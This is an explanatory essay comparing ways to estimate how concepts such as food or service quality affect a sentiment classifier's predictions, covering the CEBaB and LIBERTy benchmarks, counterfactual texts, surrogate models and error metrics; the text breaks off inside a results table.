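# Explaining a trained model by intervening on it or on a retrained substitute: which is more faithful?

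## The question and the ideas it rests on

A sentiment classifier is a program that predicts from a piece of text how favourable the writer's opinion is. Given the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", it might predict four stars out of five. Anyone who has to rely on that prediction, or find out why it is wrong, may want to know how much the remark about the food contributed to it. For example, would the program have predicted two stars if the review had called the lobster terrible, or three if it hadn't mentioned the food?

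Reading the program's code does not answer this question. Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (the weights) set by training, and no single weight stands for food. Researchers have tried two approaches. One is to work on the trained network itself, by running it on altered text or altering its internal states partway through a run. The other is to build a second network, which either lacks the concept of food or copies the first network's predictions, and study that instead. The *explained model* is the network whose behaviour needs explaining, and a *substitute* is any second network that stands in for it.

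In 2022 one group of researchers suggested that explanations benefit from staying close to the model being explained. The evidence since then has been mixed, partly because people use "faithful" to mean two different things.

### The model, the concept and the effect

A language model turns a text x into a long list of numbers, the representation φ(x). In the restaurant experiments, the language model is often BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which was trained on a large amount of general text before it was trained on reviews. An output head N then converts φ(x) into scores, one for each star rating. The whole prediction is N(φ(x)), and N alone is also used as the name of the model being explained.

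A *concept* is a property of the text that a person would recognise, with a small set of values. For example, food quality can be positive, negative or unknown (the review does not mention it). Many different words in a text can convey the same concept. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) points out that if someone deleted a politician's name from a news article, a classifier could probably still work out who the article was about. Similarly, a review may still contain plenty about the food after the word "lobster" is deleted.

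The lobster review is a toy example from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of real restaurant reviews that paid workers rewrote one concept at a time. When the food went from negative to positive, human readers raised their overall rating by 1.84 stars on average, and a BERT classifier raised its prediction by 1.90. When the service went from negative to positive, readers raised their rating by 0.98 stars and the classifier by 1.42. An explanation of the classifier has to recover the 1.42, even though the readers' 0.98 may be a more sensible weight for service.

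### Why a correlation is not an effect

The obvious estimate, which compares the average prediction for reviews that praise the food with the average for reviews that complain about it, can be badly wrong. Suppose a classifier responds only to service, predicting five stars when the service is good and one star when it is bad. Suppose also that good food goes with good service in nine reviews out of ten, and bad food with bad service equally often. The average prediction is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 stars for reviews that praise the food and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 stars for reviews that complain about it. The estimated effect of food is 3.2 stars, although its true effect on this classifier is zero.

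Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, deliberately built such a case. They trained an image classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on a dataset in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, so repainting a bar did not change its prediction. They then applied TCAV, an explanation method that finds a direction in a network's internal states associated with a concept and measures how sensitive the output is to movement along that direction. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible, probably because colour and orientation were strongly correlated in the data.

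The investigator wants the result of an *intervention*, which means setting the food to a new value, leaving everything else about the evening as it was, and seeing what the classifier does. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this, the do-operator. Conditioning on C = c means selecting the cases in which concept C has the value c, along with whatever usually accompanies it, whereas do(C = c) means setting C to c, which breaks the link between C and what usually accompanies it. In the invented example, conditioning on food gives a difference of 3.2, while do(food) gives 0.

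Abraham and colleagues use the operator to define the individual causal concept effect, ICaCE, or *concept effect* for short. Let u be the state of affairs behind a review (this diner, this evening), and let x be the review that came out of it, with concept C at value c. The effect of changing c to c′ is

E[ N(φ(X)) | do(C = c′, U = u) ] − N(φ(x)).

The first term is the prediction the model would give, on average, for texts written about the same evening with the concept changed. The second is the prediction it gave for the original text. Both are lists of scores, so the effect is a list too, and a method can get its direction right but not its size. Averaging the effect over many situations gives the causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues defined earlier. This average describes the model's overall behavior and may hide large differences between reviews.

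The difficulty is in the first term. A diner who enjoyed the lobster wrote one review, and the *counterfactual text*, the review the same diner would have written after a bad lobster, does not exist. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually meet it with people. A patient either took the drug or did not, and nobody sees the other outcome. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) note in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that the problem persists for neural networks, even though a network is deterministic and open to complete inspection. For the patient, the missing piece is the outcome, whereas anyone with access to N can run it again but lacks the right text to run it on.

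The true counterfactual can't be produced exactly because, as Gat, Calderon and colleagues argue in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023), that would take complete knowledge of the process that produced the review. Researchers instead use an *approximate counterfactual*, which is either a version edited by a person or a language model, or a different real review with the desired concept values. Even the reference values they use to grade explanation methods are based on such texts.

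### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces humans and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. "The food mattered most" is a plausible explanation of almost any restaurant rating, but it is false for the service-only classifier above.

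*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives two extreme cases to show how faithfulness differs from plausibility. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would persuade nobody. If we instead asked people which features they would use themselves and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, it would be entirely plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations close to the second case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it.

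Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should not use human opinion of its quality, because people who could judge its faithfulness would not need the explanation. Benchmarks built on concept effects can follow this rule even when people write the edited texts, since the answer comes from the explained model's own output on those texts. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no. Any explanation simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a difference between them.

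Researchers do not agree on how to measure those degrees. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied three common measures for explanations that score or select parts of the input. For every two of these measures, they constructed cases where the two rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that requiring faithfulness in general does not specify what claim about the model is being made or which comparisons would test it. That seems right, and it means we cannot say whether an in-place method or a substitute is "more faithful" until we specify the claim.

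### Four ways to estimate the effect

Every method considered here has to produce a number for the prediction that nobody observed. The options differ in which network does the producing.

| Option | What the investigator does | Which weights produce the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Change the text | Runs the explained model on an approximate counterfactual | The explained model's, throughout |
| Change the hidden states | Removes or resets the concept inside the explained model's representation of the original text | The explained model's up to the point of change; after that, its own output head or a newly trained one |
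| Retrain without the concept | Trains a second language model that lacks the concept, with a new output head | The substitute's for the altered prediction; the explained model's for the original one |
| Train a surrogate | Trains a second model to reproduce the explained model's outputs, then changes the concept there | The surrogate's, at least for the altered prediction |

Changing the text does not change the network, so any error in the estimate comes from the text. The edit may have changed the tone as well as what the review says about the food, or the matching review may come from a fussier diner. The retrained model and the surrogate add another source of error, because the second network may respond differently from the first even when the change of concept is perfect.

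The boundary between working in place and using a substitute is less clean than the table's rows suggest. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) works on the hidden states, removing from a representation the directions that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept. CausaLM retrains, producing a second copy of the language model that has "forgotten" the concept. Yet Abraham and colleagues give one formula for both,

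N′(φ′(x)) − N(φ(x)),

where φ′(x) is the representation without the concept and N′ is a classifier trained on such representations. In CausaLM everything behind the first term is new. In INLP the language model is the original one with a projection applied to its output, but under this formula the head is new. A strict *in-place intervention* leaves every weight as it was, and INLP in this form only partly qualifies.

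### The 2022 suggestion

INLP and CausaLM both estimate what happens when a concept disappears from the input, and INLP did better in the CEBaB experiments. Abraham and colleagues note that INLP intervenes on the original model, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. The simple baseline that did best overall also uses the original model directly, by running it on another review with matching labels. They conclude that "a tight connection to the original model may underlie success on CEBaB".

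They present this as a conjecture, and they ran no experiment that varied the closeness of the connection while holding everything else fixed. INLP and CausaLM also differ in other ways. INLP uses linear projections, while CausaLM uses an adversarial training objective and, unlike INLP, tries to control for correlated concepts. The paper's conclusion does not return to the idea, and one of its own results fits the conjecture poorly. S-Learner, a logistic regression that predicts the explained model's output from the concept labels alone, does not use the model's internals, yet it too matched the best score on at least one measure.

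Within the year, Wu and colleagues (four of the five had worked on CEBaB) trained surrogates to imitate the explained model on both original and approximate counterfactual texts, and reported state-of-the-art results on the same benchmark. These surrogates are a harder case for the conjecture because they don't use the original model's weights. The conjecture can still hold if a tight connection means having learned from the original model's responses to changed inputs, since the surrogates' connection is then very tight, but it becomes a claim about training data.

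### Two questions under one word

Benchmarks like CEBaB test whether a method predicts how the explained model's output changes when the input changes. Gat and colleagues build on this to set a minimum standard of faithfulness, which is that a method should rank one concept above another only if the first has a larger causal effect. A method can meet that standard without explaining what happens between input and output.

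Even this requires more than copying the model's ordinary predictions. A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely its outputs agree with those of the explained model, and investigators often measure it on ordinary inputs. Suppose a surrogate for the service-only classifier responds only to food. Because food and service agree in 90% of reviews, the two models also agree on 90% of reviews. But the surrogate gives the effect of food as four stars, when the true effect is zero.

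*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found a milder mismatch in practice when it compared eleven language models on yes-or-no reading questions. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 between their predictions and 0.45 between their responses to the deletion of a sentence. None of these models was trained for the study to copy another, so a purpose-built surrogate may well do better.

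Describing the explained model's internal computation is a different task. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on faithfulness tacitly assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, pointing out that two sorting algorithms can return the same output for every list but work in entirely different ways. A surrogate could therefore predict every concept effect perfectly and still misdescribe how the explained model works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to give an algorithm that matches the model's internal computation as well as its behaviour, and to specify where in the network that algorithm is implemented.

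The two tasks do share evidence. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn against a sharp division between behaviour and mechanism, because patterns of error and odd responses to edge cases help to rule out candidate mechanisms. A surrogate that mispredicts the effect of food has also failed to describe the computation, at least where food is concerned, but it is harder to tell what a correct prediction shows about the computation.

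Intervening on the original model does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. Suppose an investigator erases food from the explained model's own hidden states and the predicted rating drops. The investigator then knows that something in those states mattered to the output, but not whether the model normally uses them to represent food, or how it combines food with the waiter and the decor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, treats showing that an intervention changes behaviour as a much weaker claim than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it. An investigator who finds the same drop in a retrained substitute must also justify the inference from the substitute's hidden states to those of the explained model.

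## How a model's real response to a concept is measured

To grade an explanation, researchers run the explained model on two texts that should differ in only one concept. The hard part is getting these texts. For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues paid people to edit restaurant reviews. For *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write both texts from a list of facts, changing one fact and whatever depends on it for the second text.

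### Paying people to rewrite reviews

CEBaB starts from 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 American restaurants. Diners wrote them in 2010, according to Abraham and colleagues' datasheet, and the editing took less than four weeks in early 2022. The sample skews negative, with 1,207 two-star reviews, more than half the total, and only 395 five-star reviews, according to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*.

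Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned 25 cents for each text they rewrote. For each rewrite, they had to make one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) good, make it bad or remove any clue about it, while keeping everything else the same. Five workers then judged which of these three values the finished text conveyed, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label counts if at least three of the five chose it. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts.

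One record in the public repository of Abraham and colleagues is a complaint about an overbooked restaurant that ignored reservation times. All five workers marked the service as negative. Four marked noise as unknown and one as negative, and the overall ratings were four ones and a two. The record has no labels for food or ambiance. Such gaps are common. Food labels exist for 14,065 texts, but noise labels for only 9,541.

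In 99% of edits, the majority label matched the goal the workers were given. 88% of texts got a majority star rating. An *edit pair* is two texts that come from the same review and differ only in their label for one concept. There are about 9,800 of these pairs. In a typical pair, one text reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible", the other says the food was above average, and the majority rating rises from two stars to three.

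Matching labels do not guarantee that only one concept changed. In another pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The labels show ambiance changing from negative to unknown. The edit reversed the writer's whole opinion, so the majority rating rises from one star to five, but the benchmark counts the entire increase as the effect of removing a complaint about the ambiance.

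Abraham and colleagues kept all versions of a review in the same part of the data, so that no model would be tested on a rewrite of a review it had seen in training. They also made two training sets. The inclusive set has all 11,728 training texts, while the exclusive set has 1,755, one version of each review. A classifier that sees a review along with its edits could learn the effect of each concept by comparing them, which real training data rarely allow. They therefore used only the exclusive set to train the classifiers they set out to explain.

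### How much two editors differ

For 176 combinations of review and goal, there are two separate edits. If the edits were perfect counterfactuals, readers should rate both about the same. In 132 of these pairs, both edits have a majority rating, and in most of those the two ratings differ by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues conclude that editing adds some noise but has no major impact on the final score.

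One star is a lot compared with the effects being measured, though. Removing praise of the service lowers readers' ratings by 0.53 stars on average, and changing a noisy restaurant to a pleasantly quiet one raises them by 0.72. For a single review, the choice of editor can affect the rating as much as changing the concept does. The check also compares readers' ratings, whereas the benchmark uses a classifier's output, which may change with differences in wording that readers ignore.

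Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of this noise from an average effect, provided the noise has no consistent direction. The noise still affects the error score used to rank explanation methods, because that score averages distances, which are never negative and so cannot cancel out. Even a method that predicted the ideal effect for every review would get an error above zero.

### From pairs of texts to effects

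Once the pairs exist, the measurement is a subtraction. Let x be one text of a pair and x′ the other, in which concept C has changed from c to c′. The measured individual effect is

ICaCE = N(φ(x′)) − N(φ(x)).

The measurement uses a single edited text in place of the average in the theoretical definition. The measured average effect, CaCE, is the mean of these differences over all pairs with the same concept change.

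The table gives the average effects for a BERT classifier in stars, with the change in readers' ratings in brackets. Abraham and colleagues got a number of stars by taking the classifier's most probable rating for each text instead of its full list of probabilities.

| Concept | Negative to positive | Negative to unknown | Unknown to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 (1.84) | 1.00 (1.37) | 0.82 (1.02) |
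| Service | 1.42 (0.98) | 0.89 (0.91) | 0.45 (0.53) |
| Ambiance | 1.27 (0.93) | 0.79 (0.91) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| Noise | 0.75 (0.72) | 0.44 (0.48) | 0.23 (0.47) |

For every concept, deleting a complaint raises this classifier's rating more than adding praise does. For service and noise, it raises the rating about twice as much. A method that gives each concept a single importance score cannot show this difference.

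Abraham and colleagues nevertheless grade methods only on individual effects. They think the most practical question is why a model gave a particular output for an actual input, and an average effect does not answer that.

### Scoring an explanation

An explanation method receives the original text and the proposed change, but not the edited text, and has to predict the effect. The *ICaCE-Error* is the average distance between its predictions and the measured effects:

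ICaCE-Error = (1/n) × Σ Dist(t, e),

where n is the number of pairs, t is the measured effect for a pair and e is the predicted one. Both are lists with one entry per star rating. Write ‖t‖ for the length of t, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The three choices of distance, in the form Gat and colleagues give, are:

- Cosine distance, 1 − (t · e) / (‖t‖ ‖e‖), compares directions only. It is 0 if the two effects point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.
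- L2 distance, ‖t − e‖, depends on both direction and size.
- Norm difference, | ‖t‖ − ‖e‖ |, compares sizes only.

Suppose the classifier assigns the lobster review probabilities of (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.15) for one to five stars, so four stars is the most likely rating. After the review is edited to describe the lobster as terrible, the probabilities are (0.15, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05), and two stars is most likely. Subtracting the first list from the second gives the measured effect, t = (0.10, 0.40, 0, −0.40, −0.10). Its length is √0.34, or about 0.58.

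Suppose a method predicts e = (0.20, 0.10, 0, −0.20, −0.10). This prediction correctly moves probability from high ratings to low ones, but it sends too much to one star and too little to two. The length of e is √0.10, or 0.32, and t · e = 0.15, so the cosine distance is 1 − 0.15/(0.58 × 0.32), or 0.19. The difference t − e is (−0.10, 0.30, 0, −0.20, 0), which has length √0.14, so the L2 distance is 0.37. The norm difference is the difference between the lengths of t and e, which is 0.27 when computed from the unrounded lengths. The next table compares this prediction with three simpler ones.

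| Predicted effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.10, 0, −0.20, −0.10) | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Half the measured effect | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| The measured effect with every sign reversed | 2 | 1.17 | 0 |
| No effect (five zeros) | undefined | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the third prediction, bad lobster improves the rating, yet the norm difference is perfect. A low norm difference therefore means little without a low cosine distance.

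None of these distances accounts for the order of the stars. Moving 0.4 of the probability from four stars to five has an effect of the same length as moving it from one star to five, although the second change is four times as large in stars. The errors are in units of probability, and they aren't directly proportional to the star effects in the first table.

### What a method would score by predicting nothing

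The last row of the table matters for every published result on CEBaB. If a method always predicts zeros, its L2 distance and norm difference for each pair both equal ‖t‖. Averaged over all pairs, both errors equal the average size of the true effects. A method's L2 error must be lower than that average to be evidence that the method captures anything about the model. The cosine distance for a zero prediction requires dividing by zero, so the software has to fill in a value, and 1 is a natural choice.

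The L2 distance is never smaller than the norm difference, and the two are equal only if the predicted effect points in exactly the right direction or one of the effects is zero. So when a method's L2 distance and norm difference are nearly equal, its cosine distance tells these cases apart. A value near 0 means the method gets the direction right but the size wrong, and a value near 1 means it predicts almost no effect.

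This happened when Abraham and colleagues tested methods on an LSTM, an older type of neural network, that sorted reviews into positive and negative. CausaLM had an L2 error of 0.28, a norm difference of 0.28 and a cosine distance of 1.00. Near-zero predictions would produce this pattern, yet the L2 error was the second best of seven methods. The paper's baseline, a random explainer that subtracts one random list of probabilities from another, does not reveal the problem, because its L2 error on this task was 0.58. Predicting no effect gives a much lower error than guessing at random because most true effects on this task are small.

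The same reasoning applies to the five-star BERT classifier. TCAV's cosine distance there is also 1.00, its L2 error is 0.82, and its norm difference is 0.78, so the average true effect must be about 0.8 in size. An L2 error close to 0.8 on that classifier is therefore no better than predicting no effect. The equivalent number for the two-class LSTM is about 0.28, so raw errors from different tasks cannot be compared.

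### Generating the counterfactual from a known process

Toker and colleagues object to using human edits as the reference. An editor changes a finished text, whereas a true counterfactual would come from changing one thing in the process that produced the text and running it again. Nobody knows that process for a restaurant review, so Toker and colleagues built their own processes for producing text.

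Each of the three is a *structural causal model*, a set of variables in which a formula computes each variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. One is for job applicants' personal statements, one is for patients describing symptoms on a medical forum, and one is for interviews with nurses about their work. The model being explained has to predict the applicant's quality, the patient's disease or the nurse's risk of violence. Each causal model has at least eight variables, including the one to be predicted.

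In the applicant data, for example, the formula for education is

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise,

rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Race, age group and gender are coded as numbers, with 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Education in turn affects work experience, social status, volunteering and certificates, and the applicant's quality depends on education, experience, volunteering and certificates. Gender can affect quality only by way of education.

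GPT-4o turns the resulting values into a text of 300 to 350 words on average, using a persona with details such as a motive for choosing the career, and a template for the text's structure. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the personas and derived many of the templates from real documents, including 1,310 posts on a Reddit medical forum. Without the personas and templates, the texts were generic and repetitive.

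The counterfactual then follows three steps from Judea Pearl's theory:

1. *Abduction*: recover the noise terms, persona and template behind the original text. In real life they would have to be inferred, but here the program recorded them.
2. *Action*: set the chosen concept to its new value.
3. *Prediction*: recompute everything that depends on it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

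For example, a Black woman of 41 has the codes 0 for race and 1 for age group. If her noise term for education is 0.05, the formula gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.45, which rounds to 0, a high-school education. If the applicant is a man instead, the result is 0.85, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. The counterfactual statement therefore differs in both gender and education. A human editor told to change only the gender would probably have changed a few words and left the education alone. The edited text gives the effect of gender by itself, while the regenerated text also includes the effect gender has through education.

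GPT-4o runs at a temperature of zero, so it always picks the most likely next word. Each change therefore produces exactly one counterfactual text, and the measured effect equals the theoretical one, at least relative to this artificial process. With random sampling, the two texts would also differ because of unrecorded random choices. The three test sets contain 1,317 pairs for the nurses, 932 for the patients and 998 for the applicants.

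### Getting the order right

Toker and colleagues average the cosine distance, the L2 distance and the norm difference into a single error. This makes methods easy to rank, but it hides the pattern that shows when a method predicts nothing. Their second measure reveals that pattern.

The measure is *order-faithfulness*, Gat and colleagues' minimum standard for ranking effects, which they stated for average effects. They proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, while a method that uses only observed correlations can fail it if there is a hidden common cause. The proof assumes the approximations are correct on average, so it does not show that any particular editor or language model produces good ones.

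Toker and colleagues apply the idea to individual texts. For two possible changes to the same text, they subtract one measured effect from the other, do the same with the predicted effects, and calculate the share of entries whose signs agree. Suppose that more education changes the probabilities of weak, promising and outstanding by (−0.30, 0.10, 0.20), and that a higher age changes them by (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05). The difference is (−0.20, 0.05, 0.15), with signs −, +, +. If a method gives these two changes the scores (−3, −1, 4) and (−1, 1, 0), the difference is (−2, −2, 4), with signs −, −, +. Two of the three signs agree, so the method's score is 0.67.

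The method's scores here are far too large to be changes in probability, but this does not affect the result. Order-faithfulness therefore suits methods that score importance on an arbitrary scale, though it cannot show whether a method gets the size of an effect right. Guessing each sign at random would score about 0.5. Predicting no effect at all would score close to 0, because a difference of zero has no sign to match.

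### Are generated texts a better reference?

The main argument against human edits is that people and language models edit in the same way, by changing as little as possible. A language model's edits might then do well on CEBaB because they resemble the human ones. Toker and colleagues make the stronger claim that such a test measures how well models imitate human editing, not causal effects. In their experiments, explanations based on a language model's edits lost the lead they had held on CEBaB.

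The suspicion is reasonable, but the reversal doesn't prove it. The new texts are also longer, their concepts influence one another, and GPT-4o wrote all of them. Any of these differences could have changed the ranking. The stronger claim also goes too far, because a classifier's response to a human edit is a causal effect of that edit. It remains uncertain how closely the edit matches the change in the concept it stands for.

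Generated texts have the same problem in another form. In one published pair of statements, the applicant's social status changes from low to medium while all the other listed facts stay the same, but only the second statement mentions leading teams and boosting brand visibility. The pair is an exact counterfactual by the formal definition, since GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the text, but a hiring model's response to it may partly reflect these added claims rather than social status. Deterministic generation ensures that the same facts always produce the same text, but a small change in the facts can still produce a rather different text.

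Toker and colleagues measured how strongly five models respond to each concept by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1, which they had not trained for the task, scored between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts in the nurse interviews, from race to department. They attribute such models' weak response to demographic concepts to safety training. But the scores are nearly identical for seven unrelated concepts, so it seems more likely that the model is responding to the rewording that comes with every regenerated text.

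Thirteen annotators checked samples of the data. They found the texts fluent and rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as counterfactuals. They could find or infer 100% of the concept values in the patients' posts and 98% in the interviews, but only 85% in the job applications, where GPT-4o may have left out sensitive details. This matters because changing a value that is missing from the text cannot affect the model as intended.

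The causal models are also simplifications of the world. Toker and colleagues reply that this does no harm, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model it explains, whatever that model learned and from whatever data. That is a good defence of the benchmark as a test of explanation methods, but the benchmark is a less reliable guide to how a hiring model would respond to real applicants, who may convey their background quite differently from how GPT-4o does.

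### What a good score can establish

Both benchmarks compute their reference effects by running the explained model on two texts and subtracting one output from the other. This calculation doesn't use the model's hidden states, so a surrogate can get a perfect score without resembling the explained model internally.

A method that intervenes on hidden states gets no credit for finding the right ones, and it loses points if the intervention has side effects that a change in the text would not have. A claim such as "the network combines food and service in its eighth layer" cannot be scored until someone derives a predicted output from it. Toker and colleagues say that they do not claim their benchmark reveals how language models represent concepts internally.

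## Running the trained model on counterfactual texts

The most direct way to find out how the explained model would respond to a changed concept is to give it a text in which the concept has changed. The investigator finds or writes such a text, runs the model on it and on the original, and subtracts one output from the other.

The benchmarks compute their reference effects in the same way, but from texts withheld from the explanation method, so the results depend on how well the investigator chooses those texts.

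The counterfactual texts do not depend on the model. Gat and colleagues point out that a developer choosing between several classifiers can therefore run all of them on the same texts. A surrogate-based method would need a separate surrogate for each classifier.

### Borrowing another diner's review

In *Approx*, the baseline that Abraham and colleagues used, the second text is a real review by someone else. To estimate how better service affects the rating of the lobster review, Approx searches for a review that praises the food, decor and service and does not mention noise. A review of a cosy place with great pizza and friendly staff would qualify, even if its writer rates more generously. If several reviews qualify, Approx picks one at random. A separate classifier supplies the concept labels, since users rarely have human labels for every text.

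The table gives the errors for BERT next to those of S-Learner, the regression on concept labels. The last column is the L2 error of always predicting no effect, estimated from TCAV's near-zero predictions.

| Classes | Approx: L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | S-Learner: L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | No effect: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | about 0.8 |
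| Three | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 | about 0.55 |
| Two | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.30 | about 0.3 |

With five classes, the L2 error of Approx is no better than that of predicting no effect, although its other two scores show that its estimates do contain information. This is because its estimates tend to have a reasonable size but not an accurate enough direction. If a predicted effect is as long as the true one, its L2 error is smaller than that length only when the angle between them is under 60 degrees, which means a cosine distance below 0.5, and Approx averages 0.61.

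With two classes, Approx clearly beats predicting no effect. Changing one concept rarely changes the class the model predicts, and a review with matching labels usually gets the same class as the human edit. Approx does worse on direction. With only two probabilities, one rises by as much as the other falls, so an estimate points either the right way (cosine distance 0) or exactly the wrong way (2). An average of 0.75 means that more than a third of the estimates pointed the wrong way. Most of those pairs probably had tiny true effects, because wrong directions on large effects would have raised the L2 error well above 0.19.

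The same split appears for the other three models that Abraham and colleagues tested (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM). With two classes, Approx had the lowest L2 error for every model, and with five classes, S-Learner did. Gat and colleagues later left the other CEBaB methods out of their experiments, saying that Approx had beaten them all. That is nearly true for the norm difference, but not for the L2 error.

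### Looking for a closer match

Four concept labels leave out most of a review's content, so Gat and colleagues also tried matching on the whole text. An *encoder* is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. They picked the review whose embedding was most similar to the original's among those with the required value of the changed concept. There were about 730 candidate reviews. They explained DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, which were all trained on reviews, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, which were only prompted.

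This table shows the errors averaged over the five models, 24 concept changes and three distances, for estimates that use one text and estimates that average ten. For comparison, it includes texts that a language model wrote.

| Where the text comes from | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
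| Match: encoder trained on generated counterfactuals | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match: same predicted labels (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match: general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Match: pretrained RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Match: sentence encoder fine-tuned to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Match: random review with the required concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

General similarity helps only a little. Two reviews can be similar because both mention lobster, even if the diners felt differently about the service.

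Fine-tuning the encoder to predict the star rating made its matches as bad as random ones. This makes sense because such an encoder places four-star reviews near each other. Suppose the original is the four-star lobster review and the investigator wants a match with bad food. The nearest candidate is likely to be a review that complains about the food but still gives four stars. The model being explained then rates both texts about the same, so the estimated effect is close to zero. The scores for BERT fit this explanation, since fine-tuning raised the cosine distance from 0.60 to 0.79 and the norm difference from 0.45 to 0.59.

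The best matching encoder came from a different kind of training. For each training review and concept change, Gat and colleagues collected four kinds of text, listed here from best to worst:

1. ChatGPT's edits that change only the chosen concept
2. Real reviews with the right concept labels
3. ChatGPT's edits that change some other concept
4. Real reviews with the wrong labels

They then trained the encoder so that the original would be more similar to the better text in each pair. For one pair, the loss is

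−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ],

where s₊ is the original's similarity to the better text, s₋ its similarity to the worse one, and τ a constant that sets how strongly a difference in similarity counts. The loss is near zero when s₊ is much larger than s₋. Adding up the six possible pairs teaches the encoder the whole order.

This reduced the error to 0.52. When Gat and colleagues added the benchmark's own human edits to the candidates, the error with the same encoder fell to 0.09. The encoder can evidently select a good counterfactual when one is available, so the main limit on matching is that 730 real reviews seldom include one.

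Averaging over ten matches helps every method, because differences between individual diners partly cancel out. For BERT, it cut the L2 error of Approx from 0.81 to 0.68, which brought it below the error of predicting no effect. Adding more matches eventually increases the error, because each further match is less similar than the last. For DistilBERT, the error of the best encoder was lowest at around 20 matches and returned to its starting level at about 100.

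### Having a language model write the text

If no suitable review exists, a language model can write one. Gat and colleagues gave ChatGPT the original review and asked it to change one concept while keeping certain others fixed.

Which other concepts to hold fixed depends on how they are causally related to the one being changed. A *confounder* influences both the concept and the text, and it has to stay the same. A *mediator* lies on the path from the concept to the text. If a patient tells a doctor about a bad cough and a sore throat, the cough may have caused the sore throat, which would make the sore throat a mediator. It should change with the cough when estimating the cough's total effect on a diagnosis, but stay fixed when estimating the direct effect.

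On CEBaB, estimates from generated texts had just over half the error of the best matching method. For BERT, ChatGPT with three examples reached an L2 error of 0.45 and a cosine distance of 0.29, far better than predicting no effect. Generating texts takes more time and money than matching, which can be up to 1,000 times faster.

Gat and colleagues got the lowest error from T5, a much smaller model they trained on CEBaB's human edits. The same group of paid workers wrote the reference texts, so T5 may have benefited from learning their habits. However, ChatGPT did almost as well without seeing any examples, so those habits can't explain much of the success.

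A second benchmark ranked the methods in the same order. Gat and colleagues took tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, and had GPT-4 rewrite them to suggest the writer's age, gender or job. The explained models had to predict the writer's position on the subject. Using texts generated by ChatGPT gave an average error of 0.39, against 0.59 for the best matching method, which had to find its matches among tweets on other subjects. But the reference texts here were GPT-4's rewrites, which use stereotypes. The teenager's version opens with "OMG, like", and the farmer's moves the scene to the fields. ChatGPT may well use the same stereotypes, which would make its edits more like the references than like anything a real teenager or farmer wrote.

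### The reversal on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues ran the same kinds of method on their generated job applications, patients' posts and nurse interviews, and the order turned around. These are the averages over five explained models and three datasets:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Match: DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 |
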